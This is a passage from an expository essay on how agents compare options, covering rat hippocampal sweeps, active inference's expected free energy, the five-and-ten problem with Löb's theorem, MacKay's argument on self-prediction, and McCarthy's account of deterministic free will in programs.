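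The third study comes closest to showing planning in the ordinary sense. In *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) had rats learn the locations of water sources, which changed from session to session. Like Vollan and colleagues, they found regular left-right sweeps, but they also found sweeps toward remembered goals interspersed among them. The goal-directed sweeps appeared with learning, predicted the route the rat was about to take, and were coordinated with activity in the prefrontal cortex. But a sweep that predicts the route could occur either before or after the rat chooses it. To show that the rat compares routes, the researchers would also need to find sweeps along a good route that it considered and rejected.

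Mesa suggests that the debate may be over, since sweeps seem to scan the surroundings by default and turn toward a goal when the animal has one. The case for two modes is good, but neither mode shows that a rat scores alternatives. At the fork, the sweeps represent both arms but don't predict the choice. In the open maze, they predict the route, but researchers haven't shown that the sweeps also represent the routes the rat rejected. Moser likewise says that planning takes more than the information in a sweep.

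Nakano and colleagues propose a maze shaped like an F, in which both choice arms branch off to the right. Fixed left-right sweeps could not alternate between these arms, so any alternation between them would have to depend on the task. If the alternation disappeared and the rats did worse than in a T-maze, that would suggest that they normally use the sweeps to choose. If it disappeared and the rats did just as well, they probably don't need the sweeps to choose.

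### Preferences as probabilities

Researchers can build a simulated rat that compares its options, then ask which comparisons would make it behave like a real one. Such rats have been built using active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. Like Ashby, Friston starts from the fact that an animal survives only if certain quantities stay within limits. A person's temperature is nearly always close to 37 °C and almost never 30 °C, so a probability distribution over temperatures can represent what her body needs. Active inference treats such a distribution as the agent's preferences, and the agent acts to bring about the outcomes it considers highly probable.

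The agent doesn't use the objective U as a prediction, even though U now seems to be one. A forecaster who gives food a high probability should lower that probability if no food appears. A hungry agent instead keeps its distribution unchanged and goes to look for food.

The agent scores each plan π by its expected free energy, and a lower score is better:

G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − E[D(Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s))]

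Here o is an outcome the agent will observe, P(o) is its preference for that outcome, and s is a hidden state, such as the location of the food. The agent's belief about the hidden state is Q(s) before the outcome and Q(s | o) afterward. E is the average over the outcomes the agent predicts from the plan.

The first term is the preference term, and it is small when the plan leads to outcomes that the agent prefers. The second is the information term. D measures how far a belief moves:

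D(Q ‖ R) = Σ Q(s) ln(Q(s)/R(s))

If the agent starts by thinking left and right equally likely and then finds out that the food is on the left, D is ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats, or one bit. The information term has a minus sign, so the agent prefers plans that will give it information. Active inference adds together the aims of gaining information and achieving a goal, while the four-legged robot kept them separate, choosing its tests by how much its models disagreed and its gait by distance.

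### Is it worth reading the cue?

Suppose a reward lies at the end of the left or right arm of a T-maze, with equal probability. Entering the correct arm scores +1 and entering the wrong arm scores −1. A cue near the start reveals which arm is correct. Going straight into an arm scores 0 on average, while reading the cue and then following it scores 1.

The usual measure of the cue's worth is its value of information, which is the expected reward of the best plan with the cue minus that of the best plan without it. Here it is 1 − 0 = 1. If the cue were right only three times in four, the expected reward for following it would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so its value of information would fall to 0.5.

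To apply expected free energy, we set ln P(o) equal to the reward minus a constant. This gives preferences of about 0.67 for the reward, 0.09 for the penalty and 0.24 for neither. The table shows −G, so a higher total is better. It omits the constant, which is the same for all two-step plans.

| Plan | Expected reward | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the left arm, then stop | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
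| Read the cue, then enter the left arm whatever it shows | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Read the cue, then enter the arm it indicates | 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 |

The information term adds 0.69 to every plan except staying put. Entering an arm is as informative as reading the cue, because the rat can tell from the reward or penalty where the reward was. Once it has read the cue, it learns nothing more by entering an arm. So the information term gives plans that use the cue no advantage, and the fourth plan is better than the third entirely because of the reward.

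A reward maximiser whose plans can depend on what it will observe would also choose the fourth plan, even without an information term. But many planners rank only fixed sequences of actions, which rules out the fourth plan because its second action depends on the cue. Without that plan, a reward maximiser is left with three plans worth 0 each and has no reason to read the cue.

Such a planner makes much the same mistake as the cart that kept delaying its push. It evaluates "read the cue, then go left" as if it would go left whatever the cue showed, but it will choose again after reading the cue. If it predicted that later choice correctly, it would value reading the cue at 1.

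The information term can partly make up for this mistake when the arms are less reliable than the cue. Suppose the correct arm gives +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, and the wrong arm does the reverse. Entering an arm now provides only 0.37 of information, while the cue still provides 0.69. An active-inference agent that ranks fixed sequences therefore reads the cue first, then plans again, enters the correct arm, and receives 0.8 on average. The corresponding reward maximiser still scores gambling and reading the cue equally.

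But the amount of information, measured this way, is a poor substitute for its value. Suppose that reading the cue in the less reliable maze takes effort worth 0.5. Reading and following it is still worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is better than gambling. The agent that ranks fixed sequences gives reading the cue a total of 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.19 and gambling a total of 0.37, so it gambles. The agent can also overvalue information. Suppose a sign in the maze shows the result of a coin toss that has no effect on the reward. If the toss is one of the hidden states in the agent's model, the agent will put in effort worth up to 0.69 to read the sign.

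If a program scores the second step using the agent's present beliefs instead of those it would have after reading the cue, the program counts the same discovery twice, once at the cue and again in the arm. An agent using a later version of the theory, called sophisticated inference, avoids this by working out what it would believe and do after each possible outcome. This also lets it consider the fourth plan in the table.

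### Why the looking stops

Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, used simulated rats in T-mazes to explain why real rats look back and forth early in learning and later stop. They describe a balance between habitual choice, which is fast but inflexible, and deliberative choice, which is slower but more versatile. In their simulations, the shift from deliberation to habit follows from the theory of active inference, without a separate rule.

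The cue example shows why this shift makes sense. Suppose after many trials the rat is 99 percent sure the reward is on the left. In the maze with reliable arms, going left is now worth 0.98, so the cue can add only 0.02. The information in the cue has fallen from 0.69 to 0.06. Under either measure, even a slight delay would make the rat stop looking. If the experimenter moved the reward, the rat would become uncertain again and have a reason to look, which matches what rats do.

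Both measures predict this pattern, so it is not evidence for active inference in particular. An experimenter could distinguish between them by offering rats a cue that tells them something they can't use to get reward. A rat that only wants reward should ignore the cue, while one that also values information should sometimes make an effort to see it.

The simulations don't show that real rats compare plans either. Pezzulo and colleagues' simulated rats evaluate their options because the model is built that way, and the neural sweeps correspond to part of that evaluation. Nakano and colleagues' simulated rat also produces sweeps that alternate between the arms, but it does so without evaluating any options.

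### Where the information term comes from

Supporters of active inference often present curiosity as a consequence of a more basic principle, that living things minimise free energy. For an outcome o that the agent has already observed, free energy is

F = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

where the average is over the agent's beliefs about s, and P(o, s) is the joint probability that its model gives to the outcome and the hidden state. An agent that lowers F brings its beliefs closer to the ones it should hold, given what it has observed.

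In 2021 Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley objected, in a paper called *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, that the expected free energy is not simply this quantity applied to the future. After a future outcome, the agent will hold the belief Q(s | o), so the natural extension is

F_future = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P(o, s)]

where the average now covers future outcomes too. But expected free energy uses the belief from before the outcome:

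G = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

G equals the natural extension, F_future, minus the expected information gain, E[ln Q(s | o) − ln Q(s)]. The agent's curiosity comes from this subtraction. If we use F_future in the maze, with the same preferences and exact updating, only the reward remains, so the agent that ranks fixed sequences has no reason to read the cue.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley add that if the preferences apply to outcomes within each hidden state, F_future penalizes information gain, so the agent avoids learning. They proposed a different objective, which scores a plan by how far the predicted future diverges from the preferred one. That objective keeps an information term and has a clearer justification.

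Later work has tried to give the original formula a better foundation. In 2024 Théophile Champion and colleagues looked for a single definition that would yield the several published versions of expected free energy. They found one that yields all of them, but it lacks a justification and doesn't allow the agent to have arbitrary preferences over what it observes. Another definition has a justification but yields only two of the versions. In 2025 Bert de Vries and colleagues derived planning by expected free energy from ordinary free energy by adding two kinds of assumption to the agent's model, one for its preferences and one that favours informative plans. This makes the mathematics consistent, but the objection largely stands because the designer has to build in the curiosity.

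## An agent that reasons about its own choice: the five-and-ten problem

The simulated rats, the heating program in Indiana and Winfield's rescuer all compare plans without first predicting which one they will pick. Each treats its next action as an input it can set to any value, and uses its model to find out what would follow. But the decision is also an event in the world, so an agent that knew its own program well enough could work out what it was going to decide. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that this knowledge can make the agent decide badly.

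"Embedded Agency" contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her world, and she will take only one of the actions available to her. To pick the best one, she has to work out what would follow from actions she is not going to take.

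The test case is a very easy decision. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program that pays out.

An agent that uses probabilities runs into trouble quickly. It would normally calculate the value of an action from conditional probabilities:

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, the probability of taking the $5 is zero, and the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0 for any outcome of taking the $5. An agent that uses logic instead gets an answer, but the answer may be wrong.

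### How a valid proof can cost five dollars

Demski and Garrabrant's agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If it finds none in the time it has, it takes the $10.

Such a proof could exist because, in standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. "If Paris is in Spain, then 2 = 1" is true because Paris isn't in Spain. Similarly, if the agent is going to take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get $0" and "if I take the $10, I get $10" are both true. They would conflict only if the agent took the $10.

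Let P be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." The agent can reason from the two programs as follows.

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Then the search will find a proof in which x is greater than y, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. So the agent will take the $5 and get $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. It won't take the $10, which makes the second half of P true as well.
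5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

So far the agent has shown only that a proof of P would make P true, not that there is one. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, supplies the rest. It applies to any consistent system of logic that includes ordinary arithmetic, since such a system can also reason about its own proofs. If the system can prove that a proof of some sentence would guarantee the sentence's truth, then it can prove the sentence. Step 5 therefore leads to a proof of P, and an agent that searches for long enough finds a proof of this kind and takes the $5. (Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length in 2016.)

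The theorem is surprising, but its proof is short. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then P is true." Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. From this and L, it can prove P. We are assuming that a proof of P guarantees P, so if L has a proof, then P is true. This is L itself, so we have now proved L. Since L has a proof, P is true.

Löb's theorem applies to a sentence only if the system can prove that the sentence is true if it has a proof. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* includes a puzzle in which a careless reading of the theorem implies that every sentence without a proof is true, including 2 = 1. The sentence "if 2 = 1 has a proof, then 2 = 1" is true, because 2 = 1 has no proof, but arithmetic can't prove that conditional sentence. The system can prove the corresponding sentence for P because the agent is programmed to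 act on what it proves.

Demski and Garrabrant call a proof like this spurious, although every step in it is valid. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent takes the $5, gets $5 as it predicted, and never finds out what it would have got for taking the $10.

The problem came out of online discussions of updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends acting in the way one's earlier self would have wanted to commit to. The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem first, and describes an agent that receives a proof from a malicious source. The agent acts on the proof only after checking that it is valid, but this gives no protection because a spurious proof is also valid.

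### The order of the search

The agent above takes the $10 by default and needs a proof only to take the $5. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent that treats the two actions alike, which helps show whether the problem comes entirely from that default. For each bill, the agent goes through the possible amounts in a fixed order and records the first amount for which it can prove "if I take this bill, I get this amount". Then it takes the bill with the larger recorded amount, or the $10 if they are equal. An imaginary device immediately determines whether any sentence has a proof, so time isn't a constraint.

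Suppose the first payoff the agent tries to prove is $5 for the $5 bill and $0 for the $10 bill. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get $0". It would then record $5 for the $5 bill and $0 for the $10 bill, and take the $5. Because the agent knows its own search order, it can prove that a proof that it won't take the $10 would guarantee that it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

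| First amount tried for the $5 bill | First amount tried for the $10 bill | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $10 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |

In the third row, the agent avoids the error only because ties go to the $10. The order in the last row fixes the problem. If the agent starts each search with the largest possible amount, a spurious proof makes a bill look better, not worse. A proof that the agent won't take the $10 would lead it to record $10 for that bill and take it, so a sound logic can't contain such a proof. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this design, only such an optimistic order guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are.

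Trying short proofs first seems a more natural rule, but it may fail in a complicated world. With two bills on a table, the genuine proofs are very short, so an agent that acts on the first comparison it proves takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a spurious proof can be short too. It skips the details of how the world works, so it hardly grows as the world becomes harder to predict, whereas the genuine proof gets longer. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* likewise expects spurious proofs to come first more often in a complicated universe. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which proof length doesn't show which predictions to trust, contrary to what some people had hoped.

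### Acting against a proof, or at random

Vladimir Nesov suggested a blunter fix, which Benson-Tilsen describes. Before considering any payoffs, the agent searches for a proof that it will not take some particular action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. People call this "playing chicken with the universe." As long as the logic is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, because taking the action would make the conclusion false. So it can't use "I won't take the $10" to prove that the $10 is worthless, and it takes the $10.

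The agent avoids the error by keeping itself ignorant of its own decision. This is harmless when the options are two bills. But if one option is to drive off a bridge, and the agent derives from a false axiom that it won't, it will drive off the bridge. Benson-Tilsen calls the strategy unappealing and thinks it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would keep the rule. He also doubts that the strategy carries over to probabilities, where a rule of taking any action assigned zero probability may raise that probability only to an infinitesimal.

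Learning agents have a similar problem, with a similar fix. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent whose beliefs come from something like a betting market. A trader in this market can bet that taking the $10 would be a disaster. If the agent believes the trader and leaves the $10 alone, nothing tests the bet, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round. The fix is to make the agent take every action occasionally. If it makes 2 percent of its choices by coin toss, it takes the $5 in 1 percent of all its choices. This costs it an average of five cents per choice, and it learns what it gets from taking each bill.

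An agent can be slightly unsure of its action and still misjudge the alternatives. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent almost always takes the left path, and knows that it would take the right path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to go badly, but only because a damaged agent would do badly anywhere. Deliberate exploration shows it what happens when an undamaged agent takes the right path. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it may treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones.

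Exploration can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. If the agent explores by stealing once at random, the theft may go well, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or doesn't think a single accident is worth punishing. But if the agent then adopts stealing as a policy, the interviewer will see that in the program and hire somebody else. Exploration is also useless where one bad trial is fatal.

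### Cutting the decision loose from its causes

The remaining repair has the agent ask what would follow if something replaced its program's answer with "take the $10", instead of what follows if the program returns that answer. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes a precise version in which the agent numbers its decisions. To evaluate taking the $10 in decision 7, for example, the agent imagines a copy of itself that is identical except that it takes the $10 immediately on reaching decision 7. The copy does take the $10, so the "if" condition is no longer false, and the agent can prove that the copy gets $10.

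The predictive controllers already treated their own actions in this way. It gave the cart that kept putting off its push a false belief about its own next move. It causes a different problem when something else in the world depends on the same program. Suppose two robots with identical programs sit in separate rooms, and each can either take $1 for itself or have $10 sent to the other. A robot that overwrites only its own decision leaves the other's unchanged, so it finds that taking the $1 always makes it a dollar richer. Both robots reason this way and end up with $1 each instead of $10. Benson-Tilsen kept the agent's real program in the question because he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves.

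A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* illustrates a stranger difficulty with an imaginary demon that would destroy the universe if anything violated the laws of physics. Nothing ever does, so the demon should make no difference to any decision. But if the agent models its alternatives as breaks in the chain of causes, it will predict the end of the universe from every action except the one the laws were going to produce anyway.

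The computer scientist Gary Drescher's account of choice depends on getting these predictions right. In *Good and Real* (2006), he distinguishes situation-action machines from choice machines. A situation-action machine follows fixed rules from situations to actions, while a choice machine works out what would happen if it took each of several actions and then takes the one whose result it prefers. This is nearly the difference between the table machine and the predicting machine. Drescher thinks that a choice machine really does choose, even if it is deterministic and could never have taken the actions it rejects, because it needs only to know what would have followed from them. The agent that takes the $5 also compares two actions and takes the one with the better predicted result. If it is a poor example of a choice machine, the reason must be that "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true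 but does not describe what would happen if it took the $10.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which cites Drescher's work as an inspiration, shows how the kind of circular reasoning that costs the five-and-ten agent $5 can help two programs cooperate. In the paper, a program called FairBot cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. If there were a proof that two FairBots would cooperate with each other, each would find it and cooperate. A proof of mutual cooperation would therefore guarantee it, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

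That is a reason to be cautious about removing Löb's theorem from an agent's reasoning altogether. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge. In some of them, the agent knows that whatever it knows is true. It therefore knows that if it knows 2 = 1, then 2 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it knows that 2 = 1. The paper offers two logics that avoid this and still describe something like human knowledge. An agent that used one of them would presumably need another way to cooperate with its copy.

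People take the $10 without any of these repairs. A woman who is sure she will take it can still ask what would happen if she took the $5. She may conclude something odd, such as that she would have to be blind, but she sees that she would have less money. Demski and Garrabrant don't think anybody yet understands how people do this.

### Telling someone what they will choose

An agent can also learn about its decision from somebody else. Donald MacKay, a Scottish scientist who worked on information theory and the brain, argued that nobody can give a person a complete prediction of her choice that she is bound to accept. Coghill (2023) writes in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* that the idea came to MacKay in about 1952, when he imagined looking at any part of his own brain. He realised that he could not see some states of his visual system,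 because seeing them would change them. The same would be true of whatever part of the brain stores beliefs.

MacKay published the argument in the journal *Mind* in 1960, as "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice". In a shorter article, he uses the example of choosing between porridge and prunes.

1. Assume that the brain is completely deterministic, and that a woman's beliefs can't change without a change in her brain.
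2. An observer records the state of her brain, B, without disturbing her, and calculates that she will choose porridge.
3. In state B, she does not believe the observer's description of B. If she came to believe it, her brain would no longer be in state B.
4. So the description is correct for the observer to believe but not for her.
5. The prediction depends on the description, so she isn't bound to accept the prediction either, until she has made up her mind.

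MacKay says the prediction has no "unconditional claim" to her assent. A prediction has such a claim if she would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it. A prediction of the time of tonight's sunset has one, because the sun will set then whatever she thinks. The prediction about porridge also has one once breakfast is over.

We can test this on three simple agents that choose between the two bills. Each receives a prediction, and its choice depends on which bill it then expects to take.

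| Agent | Expects to take the $5 | Expects to take the $10 | Predictions that are correct if believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Takes the $10 | Takes the $5 | Neither |
| Complies | Takes the $5 | Takes the $10 | Both |
| Always takes the $10 | Takes the $10 | Takes the $10 | "$10" |

MacKay is clearly right about the agent that does the opposite of what it is told it will do. The observer may know what the agent will do, but can't tell the agent and still be correct.

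An agent that acts as predicted is a harder case for MacKay. If it hears "$5" and believes it, the prediction comes true. MacKay discussed such cases and answered that although the agent would be right to believe the prediction, it wouldn't be wrong to disbelieve it, because it would then take the $10. So the prediction still has no unconditional claim on the agent's belief. But anybody can make this agent take the $5 by telling it that it will. As Demski and Garrabrant say, a predictor can control such an agent by choosing which prediction to share. MacKay's test therefore counts the agent's future as open even though someone else can control its choice.

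The third agent seems to be a counterexample as far as its action is concerned. It would be right to believe "$10" and wrong to disbelieve it. It still can't hold an accurate and complete description of its own brain, but it doesn't need one to know which bill it will take. In a similar example from Coghill, an observer who looked at his brain before a hotel breakfast could tell him that he would have the full English without beans, and he would believe it and be right.

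In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the shorter article, MacKay uses the possibility of such predictions to separate involuntary actions from voluntary ones. Once a sneeze is far enough along, nobody can prevent it by hearing that it is coming, but a person who hears that she will choose porridge can choose prunes instead. This distinction doesn't fit all voluntary actions. Suppose an honest woman finds a wallet, and a friend tells her that she will return it. She agrees, and does. The prediction was as reliable as a prediction of a sneeze, yet returning the wallet was surely voluntary.

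MacKay also claims there that an observer who tried to allow for the effect of his own prediction would never finish, because he would have to allow for the effect of allowing for the effect, and so on. That is true of the agent that does the opposite of what it hears predicted, but not of every choice. Suppose a man who hears he will eat p grams of porridge eats 60 + p/2 grams. If the observer says 100, the man eats 110. If the observer says 110, the man eats 115. The corrections shrink and converge on 120, and if the observer says 120, the man eats 120.

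### MacKay's critics

The argument drew criticism for decades. *Free will in a mechanistic universe?* (Landsberg and Evans, 1970) criticized it, and MacKay answered several of his critics in the same journal in 1971. Landsberg and Evans published an extension of their paper in 1972.

In another exchange that Coghill describes, C. J. F. Williams held that if a proposition is true for anybody, it is true for everybody, and compared MacKay's predictions with propositions like "you are mistaken in thinking that p". Suppose a man thinks it is Tuesday when it is Wednesday. "You wrongly think it is Tuesday" is true of him, but if he accepted it, it would stop being true. MacKay accepted the comparison up to a point, but answered that his predictions are "valid" for isolated observers and "logically indeterminate" for the agent until after the event. But the man's mistake is a definite fact while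 he is making it. If the comparison holds, the woman's choice of porridge may be just as definite before she makes it, even though she can't yet accept a full account of it.

J. W. N. Watkins also disliked the idea that a prediction could be true for one person and not for another. In his 1971 reply, MacKay granted that the agent has no reason to deny that distant observers have a correct prediction of his choice, and would be deluding himself if he thought he could falsify their secret expectations. This is a large concession, because MacKay had written in the shorter article that we do have the power to falsify the prediction, and that an observer who keeps quiet only denies us the opportunity. The concession leaves us only the power to falsify predictions that we hear, and it isn't obvious that the agent that complies or the one that always takes the $10 has even that.

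William Hasker proposed a prediction that says, among other things, that the woman will believe it. If the observer has calculated correctly, she does believe it and the prediction comes true. MacKay replied that she would still not be wrong to disbelieve it, since her disbelief would make it false. Hasker objected that no prediction could then meet MacKay's standard, so MacKay's conclusion was a tautology. The objection is fair for predictions that mention her belief in them. Coghill adds that what a person would be correct to believe is different from what she is able to believe. In a deterministic world, a woman who is going to believe the prediction can't do otherwise, even if disbelieving it would not be a logical error.

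Coghill's own objection concerns the word "inevitable". MacKay wants the woman's choice of porridge to be inevitable for the observer but not for her. Determinism makes it necessary that if her brain is in state B, she chooses porridge. It doesn't follow that if her brain is in state B, her choice is itself necessary, because her brain might have been in another state. The woman can accept that conditional as readily as the observer can, and the choice itself isn't necessary for either of them, so the contrast MacKay needed disappears. Coghill thinks that a version in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, can restore it.

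### No general shortcut to a decision

MacKay's argument depends on what happens when someone hears a prediction. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, asks whether a decider could work out its decision in advance by itself. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the decider's decision process, and he considers only yes-or-no decisions.

If deciders can think for as long as they like, Lloyd's answer follows from Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish running on that input. So no general method can tell whether a decider will reach a decision, let alone which one.

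Real deciders, however, have limited time. Lloyd therefore counts a failure to answer by the deadline as a "no", which makes every decision computable, and asks how long it takes to predict one. Suppose a predictor could always find any decider's answer to any question within the deadline.

1. Give every decider a number, and give every question a number.
2. Build a decider G. When G receives question k, it uses the predictor to find how decider k would answer question k, and gives the opposite answer.
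3. G also finishes within the deadline, so it has a number of its own, g.
4. When G receives question g, it has to give the opposite of the answer that G gives.

This is impossible, so no such predictor exists. A general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decider itself. G is the agent that does the opposite of the prediction it hears, except that G calculates the prediction itself. By the same reasoning, a decider that can simulate any program, including its own, can't answer every question about its future decisions in the time it has to make them.

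At one point Lloyd says that predicting our decisions takes at least as much effort as making them "on average", but his proof shows only that it sometimes does, because no method is fast for every decider and every question. His own example shows that some decisions can still be easy to predict. He would study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife knew before he did that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos he always ordered.

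Lloyd then proposes a test with four questions that a decider puts to itself. Is it a decider? Does it reason in a way that a computer could simulate? Can it at least partly model its own behaviour and that of others? Can it predict its own decisions? A decider that answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself, but Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system might pass. The test is for belief in free will, and that belief could be wrong.

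Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, argue that how quickly a choice can be predicted doesn't affect whether it is free. They imagine that researchers scan the brain and apartment of a cook, John, one night and lock a computer in a safe to simulate both. The next morning, John remembers his late wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The computer gets the omelette right whether it finishes before or after breakfast, and it would be odd if John were free in one case and not in the other.

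To Krumm and Müller, it matters whether the computer could get the answer without simulating John's thoughts about his wife. If it could, those thoughts may not have led to the omelette. If it couldn't, the prediction came from something very like John's own reasoning, and he can still claim to be the source of his choice. Krumm and Müller conjecture that a computer able to run any program can reproduce the output of most programs only by simulating them more or less step by step. They tried several ways to state this precisely but didn't prove it. A table of John's breakfasts would give the right answer without simulating his thoughts, but whoever filled it in might have to simulate him.

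The examples in this section suggest that limits on self-prediction are compatible with determinism, although the philosopher Karl Popper, whom MacKay credited with the basic logical point, thought they counted against it even in classical physics. The agent that does the opposite of the prediction it receives is a program of about two lines, and anyone who reads the program and sees the prediction can say exactly what it will do. The agent that looks for proofs is just as deterministic, even though under Nesov's rule it can never prove in advance that it will leave the $5 on the table.

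## A deterministic game program: does comparing options amount to choosing?

Two programs play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The search program tries each legal move on a board in its memory, follows the game to every possible ending, and plays the move with the best result. The table program looks up the current board in a list and plays the move written beside it. Both are deterministic, and they make the same move on every board, so nobody could tell them apart by playing against them.

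Suppose it is X's turn. X has the top left, top middle and bottom left squares, O has the middle left, centre and bottom middle, and the right-hand column is empty. The search program finds the following:

| X's move | O's best reply | Result | Score for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | None, because X has three in a row | Win | +1 |
| Middle right | Top right, to block X | Draw | 0 |
| Bottom right | Middle right, which gives O three in a row | Loss | −1 |

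The search program plays in the top right, and so does the table program, because its table lists that move for this board. A complete table needs about 4,500 entries, one for each board on which somebody still has to move. The easiest way to fill it in is to run the search program on every board and record its moves, so the table program plays the results of comparisons made before the game.

These programs are larger versions of the predicting machine and the table machine, which both followed the rule r = −s. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, the computer scientist McCarthy (2002) argued that the search program has a basic form of free will and the table program has none. He wrote that whether a system has free will of this kind "depends on its structure and not just on its behavior".

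Behaviour can still be evidence of structure if a task is too varied to memorise. McCarthy suggested a test in which an ape moves a lever to push a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize then bounces off six baffles, all in plain view, and ends up with the ape or with a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If the ape practises on 32 of them and then gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, it is probably predicting the bounces, because an ape that had only memorised the right moves would have to guess on the new arrangements.

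### What a part of a machine can do

If the search program could never have played in the middle right square, it seems wrong to count that square among its options. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore looked for an exact sense of "can". They wanted a program that evaluates the different things it can do and can show that it has these alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

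They treat the world as a set of parts that send one another signals. A part's present state and the signals it receives determine its next state. To find out what a part can do, they disconnect its output wires and ask what would happen if somebody else supplied the signals. The formula

can(p, π, s)

means that, starting from situation s, some sequence of signals on part p's output wires would bring about condition π. The signals that p would really have sent don't matter.

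Two parts are enough to show how this works. Part 1 has the state a, part 2 has the state b, and both start at 0. At each step, part 1 sends part 2 a signal u:

u = 2 if a = 0, and u = 1 otherwise

a′ = a + 1

b′ = b + u

So b goes from 0 to 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never 1. But if we cut the wire and send a 1 at the first step, b becomes 1. Part 1 can therefore put part 2 in state 1, although it never will. McCarthy and Hayes's own example includes a third part, whose signals can also raise b. That part can't put part 2 in state 1, because part 1's first signal already takes b to at least 2, and b never goes down. So even in a completely deterministic machine, there is a difference between what a part won't do and what it can't do.

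What a person can do depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at the joints and supply any movements we like, he can jump over a building. If we cut at the nerves that lead to his muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle without having learned, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright. If we cut between his decisions and the part of his brain that carries them out, he can't dial the President's private number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy and Hayes think each of these senses is useful and none is best. If we kept narrowing the sense of "can", a person could eventually do only what he actually does, and the word would be useless.

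The answer also depends on how we divide the world into parts. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who treats all the heads in a room as one part and all the bodies as another. They argue that the usual division into separate people is objectively better, because a head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads, and very few systems have two quite different divisions that each leave only a few signals passing between the parts. This argument supports dividing a room into people, but it is less useful for dividing Ashby's homeostat, because its four units all act on one another.

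In this sense of "can", the table program has as many alternatives as the search program. If we cut the wire to the screen, either program can play in the middle right square. But part 1, like the homing torpedo, doesn't represent the outputs it never produces. McCarthy and Hayes's definition gives an agent alternatives, but the agent also has to use them. They recommend that a reasoning program do so by treating every sequence of its outputs as available until it has worked out which one it will produce.

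In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) gives the example of East Germany, which deprived its citizens of choices but not of the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

### Listing options with an open theory

In McCarthy's later theory, a decision has two stages. The agent first works out its possible actions and their consequences, then selects the action whose consequences it prefers.

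The first stage uses a function, Result(a, s), which gives the situation that follows from action a in situation s. The rules of noughts and crosses provide such a function. They determine what the board will look like if X plays in the top right or in the middle right, but they don't determine which X will do, so they are a non-deterministic theory of the game. McCarthy then adds a rule for the second stage:

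Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise

Only one action follows from this rule. In McCarthy's example, greedy John can do one thing that will leave him with $2 million or another that will leave him with $1 million. Since John prefers more wealth, we can prove that he will do the first. His options come from an open theory, but he uses that theory within a deterministic calculation, so his having options doesn't contradict determinism. In the formula a* = argmax U(M(s, a)), M is Result and U is John's preference for wealth.

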